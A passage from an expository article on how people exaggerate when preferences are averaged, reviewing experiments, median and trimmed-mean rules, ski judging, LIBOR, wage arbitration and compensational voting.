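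None of the 288 group results under the mean rule matched the result that honest votes would have produced, and only eight matched the expected equilibrium. A single participant who departs from the equilibrium usually changes the result, so very few group results may match the equilibrium even when a fairly high share of individual votes do.

About 70 per cent of the results under the mean rule were efficient, meaning that no other division of the money would have made one participant better off without making another worse off. Under the scaled median, 77 per cent were efficient. When participants knew all the peaks, the gap was much wider, with 65 per cent efficient under the mean and 89 per cent under the median. Participants earned an average of 33 cents per round under the mean rule and 39 cents under the median.

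Puppe and Rollmann had chosen the peaks so that the expected equilibrium result was the same under both rules. If everyone had voted as predicted, the two groups would have earned the same. So people earned less under the mean rule because it was hard to exaggerate well, and every voter's mistakes move an average.

### Fewer people manipulate a ranking

People exaggerate under the mean rule more often than they manipulate the Borda count, a rule that turns rankings into points. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested for this manipulation of the Borda count at the University of Bonn with committees of three. Each voter gave 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to four options, and the option with the most points won. The researchers told one member of each committee what the other two preferred.

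If all three voted honestly, the informed voter's favourite got 9 points, their second choice 10 and their third choice 8, so the second choice won. The informed voter could lower the second choice's total to 8 by giving it 1 point instead of 3 and moving the hopeless fourth option into its place. The favourite then won, and the voter earned an extra 1.50 euros, many times what a student in Milan could earn by exaggerating in a single round.

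Yet informed voters did this only 11 per cent of the time in one version of the experiment and 17 per cent in another. When the researchers also showed them how the other two had voted, about half of those who could get a better result did so.

Risk probably explains the difference. Someone who gives fewer points to their second choice makes their third choice more likely to win. If one of the other voters had unexpectedly swapped the points for the informed voter's first and third choices, the third choice would have won. In the versions where informed voters did not see the other votes, 47 per cent did the opposite of the profitable manipulation and gave the most points to their second choice. These votes were insincere and strategic, but they were meant to avoid a bad result. Under the mean rule, someone whose preference is far from the expected average runs no comparable risk by exaggerating.

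A comparison with the 44 per cent in Milan overstates the contrast, though, because that figure includes 20 rounds with feedback, while the Bonn voters played three rounds and learned the results only at the end. A better comparison is with the Milan students' choices before feedback, about a quarter of which were at the predicted endpoint. Kube and Puppe regard their figure of about one half as an upper limit on manipulation in practice. That may be reasonable for rankings, but experienced students in Milan exceeded it under averaging.

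The Bonn experiment also suggests why some people misreport their preferences when they have nothing to gain from it. About a quarter of the voters who knew nothing about the others' preferences still misreported their own. To find out whether they were trying to obstruct a better-informed voter, Kube and Puppe ran new sessions with 96 people in which everyone knew that nobody had extra information. The share who misreported hardly changed. Several questionnaire answers suggested that people who had made the effort to come to a laboratory found it hard to simply report what they saw on the screen. The same difficulty may explain some of the insincere answers under the median rule.

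### From the laboratory to a real consultation

Several features of these experiments probably raise the rate of exaggeration. About 86 per cent of the Milan participants under the mean rule were economics undergraduates, and the researchers gave them worked examples of how the average determined their pay. In Karlsruhe, participants answered comprehension questions before they started and had a calculator throughout. Members of the public who answer a consultation may not know that their answers will be averaged, or that averaging can give them a reason to exaggerate.

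The Milan experiment used neutral wording to keep students' feelings about voting from influencing their choices. This may have made misreporting easier by removing any suggestion of dishonesty. But exactly sincere votes were no more common in Karlsruhe, where the instructions referred to an election, votes and a "most preferred allocation", which suggests that the wording had limited effect. Both experiments assigned participants their preferences, so neither can show how readily people would misreport their own convictions.

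The effect of group size is harder to assess, because each member of a group of five has a large influence on the average and none of these experiments tested a group of hundreds. Still, the Milan students exaggerated to gain a few cents at most, so people sometimes misreport an assigned number even when they have little to gain.

Repetition makes the biggest difference. Most public consultations happen once, so nobody can see the average and try again. The rate of about one quarter that De Sinopoli and colleagues observed before feedback is therefore a better guide to consultations than 44 per cent. Repeated play in a fixed group also gives people a reason to mislead each other that they would not have in a single vote. Some Karlsruhe participants said they had cast a bad vote in one round to mislead the others and gain in the next.

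The first-round votes in Puppe and Rollmann's experiment are another reason for caution. When participants knew only their own peaks, around a quarter of votes were exactly sincere under the median rule, and only slightly fewer were under the mean rule. The large difference in exact sincerity appeared only as participants gained experience, although the insincere votes may have been more extreme under the mean rule from the start. In a thesis that also covers a second laboratory experiment, Rollmann found that participants voted more strategically with more repetition and more information. The Karlsruhe field experiment, in which students voted once on real donations, is closer to an ordinary consultation.

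## Medians and trimmed averages

Organisers who worry about exaggeration can use the median instead of the average, or drop some of the highest and lowest answers before averaging. The median removes the reward for exaggerating, while trimming mostly leaves it in place, although trimming may restrain people who have a reputation to protect.

### Why nobody gains under the median

Moulin's 1980 result about the median can be proved without algebra. Suppose an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences, one of them has a peak of 70 and answers honestly, and the median is 50. Any other answer of 50 or more would keep the median at 50, because it wouldn't move this person below the median. An answer below 50 would either leave the median unchanged or lower it, and a lower median is further from 70. The same reasoning applies in reverse to someone whose peak is below the median, and someone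 whose peak is the median already has the result they want.

The proof holds however the other people chose their answers, so nobody has to guess what others will answer. It uses single-peaked preferences only to conclude that a lower median is worse for someone who wants 70. That step fails for the person who wants a whole bridge or no bridge. If the median is half the cost of the bridge, they may do better by answering 0.

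Groups cannot gain by acting together either. To raise the median above 50, at least one person whose preferred result is 50 or lower would have to answer above 50, and that person would like the new result less.

With an even number of people, averaging the two middle answers lets people manipulate the median. If two people want 40 and 60, the second can answer 80 to make the result 60. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* describes a version that avoids this by choosing the point between the two middle answers that is closest to the centre of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, that gives 50 whether the second person answers 60 or 80.

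Moulin also worked out which other rules are strategy-proof. A rule that uses only people's peaks, treats everyone alike and meets some mild technical conditions is strategy-proof exactly when it takes the median of people's answers and some fixed answers that the organisers add in advance. In the shared office, adding four fixed requests for 15 degrees to the five real ones would always select the lowest real request. Adding two at 15 and two at 30 would give the ordinary median, because the low and high additions cancel out.

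Spacing the fixed answers evenly along the scale gives the formula that predicts where the mean settles when people exaggerate. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* credits Caragiannis and colleagues with proving that no other arrangement of fixed answers stays as close to the mean in the worst case. In the earlier case of 51 people who want 0 and 49 who want 100, this rule gives 49, the same as the mean. Organisers can therefore protect minorities without rewarding exaggeration, provided they can explain the formula to participants.

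### The costs of the median

The ordinary median does not reflect how much people care. Suppose three residents want the town to spend 20,000 euros on a playground and have only a mild preference, while two want 80,000 and care a great deal. The median is 20,000, and the two residents can't change it by asking for more. Asking for more would raise an average, but an average is also a poor measure of intensity, because someone with a mild preference can exaggerate just as much as someone with a strong one.

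The median also has many equilibria, some of them absurd. If five people all answer 100, none of them can change the median alone, so this is an equilibrium even if they all want 20. Louis and colleagues regard such cases as largely a theoretical curiosity, since everyone would have to expect the same answer from everyone else, and people who disliked the result could change it by changing their answers together. More ordinary equilibria matter to anyone who wants to use the individual answers because, as in Milan, people can misreport on their own side of the median without changing it. The median answer can therefore match the median preference even when most people misreport.

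When people divide a budget, the medians also may not add up to the total available. If three people divide 100 euros among three projects and each gives everything to a different one, the median for every project is 0 and no project gets any money. If their answers are (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50), all three medians are 50 and the total is 150 euros. Scaling the medians to fit the budget, as Puppe and Rollmann did in Karlsruhe, makes the rule open to manipulation again.

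*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* proposes a way to make the medians add up to the budget. The organisers add the same set of extra answers to each project's list, start them all at 0 and raise them until the medians reach that total. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) notes that a suitable stopping point always exists, and that if there are several, they all give the same division.

For the three people who each support a different project, one version adds the fixed answers 0, *x*/3, 2*x*/3 and *x* to each project's list. Each list then has seven numbers, and the middle one is *x*/3. When *x* reaches 100, each project gets a third of the money. Nobody can gain by misreporting if people judge a budget by its total distance in euros from their ideal.

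This version splits the money in proportion to support when each person backs a single project, but it sometimes chooses a budget that could be improved for one person without making anyone else worse off. Another version avoids that waste by raising the fixed answers one at a time, but if 100 people want all the money for one project and 99 want it all for another, the first project gets everything. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* proves that no rule that moves the fixed answers in this way is both proportional and free of waste.

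### Why trimming leaves a reward for exaggerating

Dropping the highest and lowest answers may not stop people from exaggerating, because even a discarded answer can affect the result. If someone raises their answer from the middle of the list to the top, the organisers discard it instead of the one that used to be highest, which now counts towards the average.

Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023) show in *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* that people still have reason to give answers at the ends of the scale unless the organisers drop every answer but the middle one. In an example from their 2019 working paper, five people prefer 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. If everyone answers honestly and the organisers drop the highest and lowest answers, the result is the average of the remaining three, which is 0.35.

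The person who wants 0.85 can't gain by being the only one to exaggerate, because the organisers will drop their answer anyway. But the person who wants 0.65 can, because if they answer 1, the organisers drop the 1 and count the 0.85, which raises the result to about 0.42. The person who wants 0.85 then has a reason to exaggerate too, because their answer now counts. If they also answer 1, the result rises to about 0.47.

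The other three now want a lower result. When the person who wants 0.25 answers 0, the result falls to 0.40. When the person who wants 0.15 does the same, it falls to 0.35, and when the last person also answers 0, it falls to 0.33. Nobody can then improve the result for themselves, and all five answers are at the ends of the scale.

| Rule | Honest result | Equilibrium answers | Equilibrium result |
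|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.39 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.40 |
| Mean after dropping the highest and lowest | 0.35 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.25, 1, 1 | 0.25 |

Trimming changed the equilibrium result but not anyone's equilibrium answer. Two of the five answers are 1 and three are 0, so their average is 0.40. Dropping a 0 and a 1 leaves one 1 and two 0s, which average 0.33. Trimming removes the same number of answers from each side, so the smaller side loses a larger share and the result moves towards the larger side.

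In general, if *k* of *n* people answer 1, the rest answer 0 and the organisers drop *t* answers from each end, the result is (*k* − *t*)/(*n* − 2*t*), as long as some answers of both kinds remain. Trimming therefore also reduces the influence of an honest minority. If 100 people answer sincerely, 30 with 1 and 70 with 0, the mean is 0.30. Dropping 10 answers from each end reduces it to 0.25, and dropping 25 from each end reduces it to 0.10.

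With trimming, as with the median, five identical answers are always an equilibrium. Louis and colleagues therefore look for a strong equilibrium, meaning a set of answers that no group could change together to the benefit of all its members. They prove that every trimmed mean has exactly one strong equilibrium result. More trimming never moves this result closer to the centre of the scale or further from the median of the peaks.

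Honest answers don't follow this pattern. With peaks of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.36 and 1, the mean of honest answers is 0.33, dropping one answer from each end gives 0.22, and the median is 0.30. In equilibrium, the same three methods give 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30. So an organiser who trims hoping for a moderate result may get a more extreme one if people answer strategically.

Whether trimming is bad depends on what the organiser values. In the 2023 article, trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the payoff of the person who does worst. The trimmed average is closer to what most people want and further from what the minority wants.

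### Trimming in the laboratory

Louis and colleagues tested the three rules on 135 students at the University of Cyprus, 45 for each rule. In each round, the computer put the students into new groups of five and gave each student a different "starting point" between 1 and 100. Each group chose a "destination" on the same scale, and each student earned 100 points minus the distance between their starting point and the destination. The students played 80 rounds, except in one median session, where a technical fault stopped play after 76.

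Students could see everyone's starting points and had a little over 20 seconds to enter and change their votes, while the screen showed the other group members' votes and the result those votes would produce. This made it much easier to work out how much to exaggerate than in a postal survey. The researchers also chose sets of starting points for which the three rules should give different results, so the differences they found are larger than they would be for randomly chosen sets.

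The working paper reports how far the results were, on average, from several benchmarks.

| Average distance of the result from | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The equilibrium result | 4.6 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| The honest result | 8.5 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| The median starting point | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| The centre of the scale | 15.6 | 20.3 | 31.1 |

As predicted, results moved away from the centre and towards the median starting point as trimming increased. Under both kinds of mean, they were closer to the equilibrium than to the honest result. In a regression that modelled the results as a mixture of the two, the equilibrium had a weight of 77 per cent and the honest result 23 per cent.

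Most votes under both the mean and the trimmed mean were at an end of the scale. Students' votes were on average 20.3 points from their starting points under the mean, 19.5 under the trimmed mean and 12.5 under the median. The difference between the mean and the trimmed mean could easily be chance.

The averages conceal differences that depend on where a student stood in the group.

| Student's place in the group | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
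|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Between the middle and an end | 22.5 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| Highest or lowest | 18.7 | 16.8 | 18.6 |

Trimming made the students with the highest and lowest starting points slightly more honest. This fits the example, in which the person who wants 0.85 has no reason to exaggerate until somebody else does. Under the median, these students strayed about as far from honest votes as they did under the mean, probably because their votes rarely affected the result. The student in the middle, whose vote usually decided the result, voted almost honestly.

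Like the working paper, the published article concludes overall that trimming reduces exaggeration a little, but not enough to cancel its predicted effects on the result.

### Ski judges before and after trimming

Evidence from professional judges is more favourable to trimming. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) studied freeski halfpipe in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*. Skiers in this event perform tricks in a long snow channel, and each judge scores every run from 0 to 100. Until a rule change in the 2018/19 season, a run's score was the average of five judges' scores. Since then, panels have usually had six judges, and the organisers have dropped the highest and lowest scores.

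Judges on a panel come from different countries. When one of them shared a skier's nationality, the researchers compared that judge's score with the other judges' scores for the same run. Their data contain 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs at World Cups, World Championships and Olympic Games between the 2012/13 and 2023/24 seasons.

Before the change, judges gave skiers from their own country 0.43 points more than the other judges did in men's competitions, and 0.58 points more in women's. Afterwards, they gave 0.10 points less in men's competitions and 0.21 points more in women's. Before the change, the judge from the skier's own country gave the highest score on the panel in about 28 per cent of cases, compared with the 20 per cent expected from an unbiased judge on a panel of five. With six judges, the expected share was 16.7 per cent, and the actual shares were 19.4 per cent for men and 21.2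 per cent for women.

These raw gaps may partly reflect how strict particular judges are, so Krumer and colleagues re-estimated the bias, allowing for each judge's strictness in each season.

| Competitions | Bias before trimming | Change | Bias with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.365 | −0.240 | 0.125 |
| Men | 0.343 | −0.236 | 0.107 |
| Men's finals | 0.635 | −0.530 | 0.105 |
| Women | 0.384 | −0.213 | 0.171 |
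| Women's finals | 0.477 | −0.009 | 0.468 |

The estimated bias fell by two thirds overall, but neither the fall nor the remaining bias is statistically distinguishable from zero. The standard error of the fall is 0.168, so the data are compatible with anything from no change to the complete disappearance of the bias. Of the eleven samples the researchers analysed, only men's finals show a fall significant at the 5 per cent level. In women's finals the bias hardly changed.

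Even if the bias did fall, trimming may not be the reason, because the panels grew at the same time. A sixth judge who agreed with the compatriot would narrow the gap between the compatriot's score and the other judges' scores. Krumer and colleagues calculate that such a judge could reduce the measured bias by at most 20 per cent if the other judges did not change their scores. They estimate that the bias fell by 66 per cent, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 20 per cent.

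The official results now also mark the dropped scores as deleted, so everyone can see whose score was too high or too low to count. This gives judges who want to look impartial a new reason to score close to the others. Because the marking began at the same time as trimming, the study cannot separate the effect of trimming from the effect of publicity.

Soon afterwards, around the 2019/20 season, the organisers introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges' scores. Krumer and colleagues point out that the spread of scores for the same run did not shrink after that, which suggests that the alert did not make all the judges score more alike. The alert could still have restrained the few who favoured a compatriot.

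Another possible explanation is turnover among the judges. The data include 55 judges, of whom 29 worked before the change and 38 after it, so only 12 worked in both periods. Adjusting for strictness does not remove this problem, because a new judge may be just as strict as the old one but less partisan. The same federation runs snowboard halfpipe, which has always used trimming, so a comparison with it might have helped to show whether favouritism was declining anyway.

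Concern for reputation could explain why trimming would change a judge's behaviour at all, because a judge who cared only about helping a compatriot would still gain by giving the highest score on the panel. Unusual scores carry no direct penalty, but Krumer and colleagues think it plausible that frequently giving them harms a judge's career. This concern does not always prevent bias, since researchers have found national bias in ski jumping and figure skating, which also trim their judges' scores.

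### Why the two studies can both be right

The experimenters paid the students in Cyprus to disagree about the result, so nobody expected their votes to be similar, and a vote of 100 didn't harm anyone's reputation. Judges who watch the same run are supposed to apply the same standard, so a score far above the rest looks suspicious. The judges also exaggerated by less than a point on average, whereas the students strayed by about 20.

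Trimming is also more effective against one partisan judge than against a group. Suppose five impartial judges give a run 85, 86, 87, 88 and 89, and a sixth, who thinks it deserves 87, wants to help the skier. By giving 100, the sixth judge could raise an ordinary average from 87 to about 89.2. If the highest and lowest scores are dropped, the average rises only to 87.5. A score of 89 would have the same effect, so going higher only attracts attention.

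In the Cyprus experiment, all five members of a group had something to gain, and one person's exaggeration could bring another's discarded vote back into the average. Many public consultations are more like this experiment than like a judging panel, because the participants want different things and are often anonymous.

Trimming can also fail among professionals, as the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), an interest rate used in financial contracts worldwide, shows. Banks reported the rates at which they could borrow, and the organisers averaged them after dropping the highest and lowest quarters. For US dollars, they dropped eight of 16 submissions, according to *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings* (2012), an announcement by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator. In its *Final Notice* to the bank RBS, the FSA found that RBS had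 tried to manipulate the yen and Swiss franc rates to benefit its own trading. The UK Supreme Court quashed two traders' fraud convictions in July 2025 (*Supreme Court quashes City traders' fraud convictions*, Criminal Cases Review Commission, 2025), but the findings against the banks do not depend on those convictions.

Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2017), in *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor*, estimated how far banks could have moved such rates under different rules. An earlier version, *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (2012), replaced the lowest of the banks' real submissions each day from 2005 to 2012 with the highest. This would have moved the three-month US dollar rate by an average of 0.45 hundredths of a percentage point with trimming and 0.74 without it. Even changes this small could be valuable. Deutsche Bank calculated in 2008 that a change of one hundredth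 of a percentage point could earn or cost it 68 million euros.

The median was usually the hardest rule to manipulate, but when three banks colluded on the Australian dollar panel, which had only seven or eight members, the median moved most and the untrimmed mean least. All these figures come from simulations that hold the other submissions fixed. As Krumer and colleagues point out, Eisl and colleagues never observed banks under an untrimmed average, and the banks might have behaved differently if their most extreme submissions had counted.

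## Real budgets, arbitration and coalition elections

Evidence on exaggeration outside the laboratory comes from a donation vote, wage arbitration and coalition elections. The donation vote in Karlsruhe is the most direct test of how people respond to knowing about averaging, because the organisers told voters the rule and assigned it at random. Arbitration is a less direct test, because unions and employers often expect an arbitrator to settle near the middle but nobody has promised them an average. Elections are the weakest test, because researchers have to assume that voters see a coalition's policy as an average of its parties' positions.

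### The Karlsruhe donation vote

Each group of students in this experiment divided 100 euros between a campus bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Puppe and Rollmann expected the votes to be more spread out under the mean rule than under the median rule.

| | Mean rule | Median rule |
|---|---|---|
| Students who voted | 74 | 66 |
| Average number of voters per group | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Average result for the workshop | 64.97 euros | 70.47 euros |
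| Voters who said they had voted untruthfully | 5 (6.8%) | 6 (9.1%) |

The votes did not differ significantly between the rules in variance (p = 0.553), general level (p = 0.680) or the shape of their distribution (p = 0.830). Across both rules combined, the most common vote was to give everything to the workshop, and many others were close to a 70–30 split in either direction. Only five people voted for an equal split.

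A rough calculation suggests that, with so few voters, the test had a good chance of detecting a difference only if one variance was at least about twice the other. Exaggeration by everyone would probably have produced a difference that large. If every voter had given all the money to one project or the other, and the average had still been 65 euros, the variance would have been 2.7 times that of votes spread evenly from 0 to 100. But the experiment would probably have missed the exaggeration if only a fifth of the voters had each added 20 euros to their favourite project.

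At least 44 of the 74 voters under the mean rule could have voted more extremely than they did. Of the 138 voters who stated their sex, 28 gave one of the projects at least 99 euros. Even if those 28 and the two voters who did not state their sex all voted under the mean rule, 44 voters under that rule would remain. In the equilibrium described earlier, at most one voter in each of the 15 groups could vote more extremely.

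Of the five people who admitted voting untruthfully under the mean rule, four had chosen the best vote, or come very close to it, given what they believed about the other votes. One of them wanted the workshop to get 85 euros, expected it to get 51 and voted for 100. Another wanted an equal split but gave the workshop nothing, and expected the result to be 50. The fifth person thought an equal split was best for the community, but gave the workshop 80 euros because he would probably never use the garden.

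About one in twenty voters admitted to exploiting the average. Admissions of strategic voting were slightly more common under the median rule, where voters had little or nothing to gain from it. One of those voters took an extreme position to leave garden supporters "the necessary room for a high median."

### Why the students exaggerated so little

A feeling of powerlessness is an unlikely explanation. Puppe and Rollmann asked voters to rate their influence on the result, from none to decisive, and compared the ratings with how far each vote had moved it. They classified 81 per cent of voters under the mean rule as overestimating their influence.

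Unlike the laboratory participants, though, the students earned nothing from the result. In a group of five, someone who wanted 80 euros for the workshop and voted for 100 would move 4 euros from one student project to another. Voters expected about nine people to take part, so they would have expected to move little more than 2 euros. Even a slight dislike of misreporting could outweigh that.

These students also had their own opinions rather than assigned peaks. A student who thinks the garden deserves 30 euros may want to record that opinion, or may think it unfair to give the garden nothing. Students who take five minutes to vote without pay may care more than most about a fair division.

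They also voted only once, so the fairest comparison is with laboratory participants' choices before feedback. In that comparison, the difference is smaller than the laboratory averages suggest.

Puppe and Rollmann conclude that "very different principles" govern voting in the field and in the laboratory. That may be right, but the two settings differed in payment, repetition, feedback and the source of people's preferences. An experiment with assigned preferences, a single vote and no payment would help to show which of these differences matter.

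### When an arbitrator splits the difference

In arbitration, two parties who cannot agree let an outsider make a binding decision. In the conventional form, each side states its position and the arbitrator may award anything. An arbitrator who always chose the midpoint would be applying the mean rule to a group of two. Suppose a police union wants a pay rise of 6 per cent and the city offers 2 per cent. If the union asked for 6 per cent, it would get 4, so to get 6 it would have to ask for 10. The city could then lower its offer, and because the scale has no top or bottom, the two sides could keep moving further apart.

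Some practitioners believe that parties reason this way. *Arbitration Forums Revisited* includes a practitioner account of panel hearings at which the parties often took unreasonable positions, apparently because they believed that extreme positions would help them when the panel looked for a middle ground.

It is harder to establish whether arbitrators split the difference. Farber (1981) pointed out in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration* that an award near the midpoint of the two offers is weak evidence that they do. If both sides expect an award of about 5 per cent, they may make offers on either side of 5, and an arbitrator who ignores both offers will still seem to have split the difference.

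Bloom (1986), in *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration*, avoided this problem by changing the offers while keeping the facts the same. He prepared four cases from real police pay disputes in New Jersey, each in three versions that differed only in the two sides' final offers, and mailed one version to each of 527 arbitrators. Fifty-five returned a decision. When the midpoint of the offers was one percentage point higher, the award was on average 0.88 points higher. A union that asked for an extra point could therefore expect to gain about 0.44 points, close to the half point it would gain if the arbitrator exactly averaged the two offers.

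The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.28, and only eight of the 55 awards were exactly at the midpoint. In Bloom's interpretation, arbitrators consider the facts but disagree about what they imply, so only the influence of the offers is visible across many awards.

Bazerman and Farber (1985), in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, found a weaker pull towards the middle. The 64 arbitrators, who each decided 25 invented cases, relied more on the facts than on the offers, especially when the offers were far apart. Bloom objected that the invented offers, unlike real ones, had no connection with the facts. In about 13 per cent of the decisions, the arbitrator awarded more than the union had asked for or less than the employer had offered, which rarely happens in practice.

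Both studies nevertheless found that a party can shift the award by changing its offer. If Bazerman and Farber are right, an offer has less influence as it becomes more extreme. Unlike a fixed averaging rule, which counts every offer in full, an arbitrator can ignore an extreme one.

### Making exaggeration risky

In final-offer arbitration, each side submits one offer, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two rather than a compromise between them. Bolton and Katok (1998) explain in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect* that its supporters hoped to restore the incentive to compromise that is lost when arbitrators split the difference. A side that asks for too much risks getting the other side's offer.

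In *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* (1980), Farber worked out how far apart the two parties' offers should be. In the model, the arbitrator has a fair award in mind and chooses the offer closer to it. The parties don't know what that award is, but they know how likely each possible value is.

Suppose an arbitrator must choose whichever offer is closer to the award they think fair, and that this award is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 6 per cent. If the employer offers 2 and the union asks for 6, each side wins half the time and the average award is 4 per cent. If the union asks for 7 instead, the midpoint between the offers rises from 4 to 4.5 and the union's chance of winning falls to 37.5 per cent. The average award is then 0.375 × 7 + 0.625 × 2 = 3.875 per cent, which is worse for the union. Asking for 5 also gives an average of 3.875 per cent. The union's best demand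 is therefore 6, the highest award the arbitrator might think fair. By the same reasoning, the employer should offer 2, the lowest.

More generally, let *G* be the gap between the offers and *f* the probability density of the fair award at their midpoint. If the union asks for a small extra amount *d*, it gains *d* in the half of cases that it wins, or *d*/2 on average. But the midpoint also rises by *d*/2, which lowers the union's chance of winning by *fd*/2, and each lost case lowers its award by *G*. The gain and the loss are equal when *G* = 1/*f*. In the example, *f* is 1/4, so the gap is 4 points. Trainor's *Final-Offer Arbitration* shows that if the fair award follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gap is √(2π)σ, or about 2.5σ.

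Final-offer arbitration therefore limits exaggeration without making the two sides agree. The less they know about the arbitrator's views, the further apart their offers should be. Farber also showed that the more risk-averse side makes a more moderate offer and wins more often.

In a laboratory test of final-offer arbitration, Kim, Promi and colleagues found that offers were generally less aggressive than theory predicted, though participants mostly responded in the expected direction when the strength of their case changed.

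### Offers in New Jersey before and after 1996

New Jersey is one of the few places where the two systems can be compared. Its police officers and firefighters may not strike, so their unresolved pay disputes go to arbitration. From 1978 to 1995 the default was final-offer arbitration. *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents* (Ashenfelter and Dahl, 2012) reports a median gap of 1.71 percentage points between the two sides' offers in 620 of these cases. In Farber's model, two parties indifferent to risk would leave a gap of that size if the fair award had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

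The gap narrowed over the years, as more employers hired lawyers or other experts. It was 2.11 points when neither side had an expert and 1.52 when both did. Employers won only 38 per cent of the cases, which fits Farber's prediction if unions were more averse to risk. Ashenfelter and Dahl emphasize another reason, that unions were more likely to have an expert. Employers won about 20 per cent of cases when only the union had one and 69 per cent when only the employer did.

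Exaggeration carried a penalty. Estimates in Kong, Silveira and Tang's online appendix imply that asking for one more percentage point lowered a typical union's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, if the employer's offer stayed the same.

In 1996 the state made conventional arbitration the default. In *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, Kong, Silveira and Tang (2025) used cases from before the change to estimate what the parties to disputes between 1996 and 2000 would have offered under the old system. The parties' actual offers were more than twice as far apart as the estimated ones. A simpler comparison of cases just before and after the change gave broadly similar results.

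This is good evidence that negotiators with real money at stake exaggerate more when they risk less by doing so, but it is weaker evidence about averaging. In conventional arbitration, an offer is only a suggestion, so a union may ask for too much simply because it risks nothing by asking. Ashenfelter and Dahl also mention that in 1996 the state stopped letting the parties rank the arbitrators and had a computer pick one at random. Parties who knew less about their arbitrator's views might have moved further apart for that reason alone.

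The exaggerated offers did not lead to worse awards. Kong and colleagues estimate that conventional offers gave arbitrators information about a third as precise as final offers did. Yet conventional awards were closer to the wage that would best serve the public, with an average squared error of 0.06, against 0.21 for final-offer awards. Nobody can observe that ideal wage, so these figures depend on the statistical model. A plausible explanation is that an arbitrator who is free to compromise can correct for exaggeration, while one who must choose between two offers may have to impose an award that nobody thinks ideal.

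### Arbitration in the laboratory

The best-known laboratory comparison of the two systems instead measured how often bargainers failed to agree and needed an arbitrator. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990; published in *Econometrica* in 1992), pairs of participants bargained over how to divide a sum of money. They could revise their offers until the demands matched or time ran out. If they failed to agree, the experimenters drew the arbitrator's fair award at random, from the same distribution under both systems.

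Disputes were at least as common under final-offer arbitration as under conventional arbitration, although conventional arbitration should lead to more disputes if expecting a compromise discourages concessions. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) found that the dispute rate was 10 percentage points higher under final-offer arbitration.

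But the conventional arbitrator in this experiment imposed the random award whatever the parties had demanded, so the result does not show how people behave when they expect an arbitrator to split the difference.

Later experiments disagree about whether final-offer arbitration leads to more disputes than conventional arbitration. Dorobiala and colleagues, whose conventional arbitrator also ignored the parties' positions, found that the answer depended on timing. When bargainers submitted their final offers after negotiating, disputes were 15 percentage points more common than under conventional arbitration. When they submitted them before negotiating, disputes were 4 points less common, a difference too small to separate the two systems. In experiments by Kritikos, about a tenth of negotiations ended in dispute without arbitration. Conventional arbitration raised that to a third, but final-offer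 arbitration raised it only slightly.

### Voting for a party more extreme than oneself

Voters may face a similar incentive in countries where several parties govern together. Suppose a government's policy is the average of its parties' positions, weighted by their seats. The policy would otherwise be at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but a voter wants 6. Shifting one per cent of the weight to a party at 6 would move the policy to 5.01, while shifting it to a party at 9 would move it to 5.04. The voter may therefore do better by supporting a party they consider too extreme. Political scientists call this compensational voting, because the voter compensates for the way a coalition dilutes each party's programme.

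Orit Kedar tested the idea in *When Moderate Voters Prefer Extreme Parties* (2005), using election surveys from Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway. In her statistical model, voters could care both about how close a party was to their own views and about how much its presence in parliament would move policy toward those views. The estimates supported her expectation that the effect on policy would matter more in the Netherlands and Norway, where parties usually have to share power, than in Britain and Canada, where one party often governs alone.

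We would expect this pattern if voters understood that coalitions average their parties' positions. But political systems were not assigned to these countries at random, and the countries also differ in how many parties they have and how far apart those parties are. Voters can also choose an extreme party without misstating their opinions, so people who would never exaggerate on a form might still vote for one.

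George Rabinowitz and Stuart Elaine Macdonald had already offered a different explanation in *A Directional Theory of Issue Voting* (1989). In their account, most people have only a general sense of which side of an issue they are on and how strongly they feel. A voter's liking for a party on an issue is the voter's distance from the neutral point multiplied by the party's, with distances counted as positive on one side and negative on the other. If the neutral point is 5, a voter at 6 gives a party at 6 a score of 1 × 1 = 1 and a party at 9 a score of 1 × 4 = 4. The voter prefers the more extreme party without thinking about coalitions, unless that party seems irresponsibly extreme.

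The two theories often predict the same vote, but they differ when policy is already further to one side than the voter wants. The table shows which party a voter at 6 would choose from three parties at 4, 6 and 9.

| How the voter chooses | If policy would otherwise be 5 | If policy would otherwise be 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest party | 6 | 6 |
| Compensation | 9 | 4 |
| Direction and intensity | 9 | 9 |

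In *Candidate Positioning and Voter Choice* (2008), Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling ran survey experiments with a national sample in the United States. They described candidates' positions on health care, chosen so that the theories predicted different votes. Choosing the closest candidate was about twice as common as discounting, in which voters assume that a candidate will move policy only part of the way to the candidate's stated position. It was about four times as common as directional voting.

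Discounting follows the same logic as compensation, so these results favour Kedar's explanation over the directional one, though most people followed neither. But the respondents were choosing between individual candidates, and a voter can expect a politician to achieve only half of a promise without knowing anything about averages.

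## When the average is only advice

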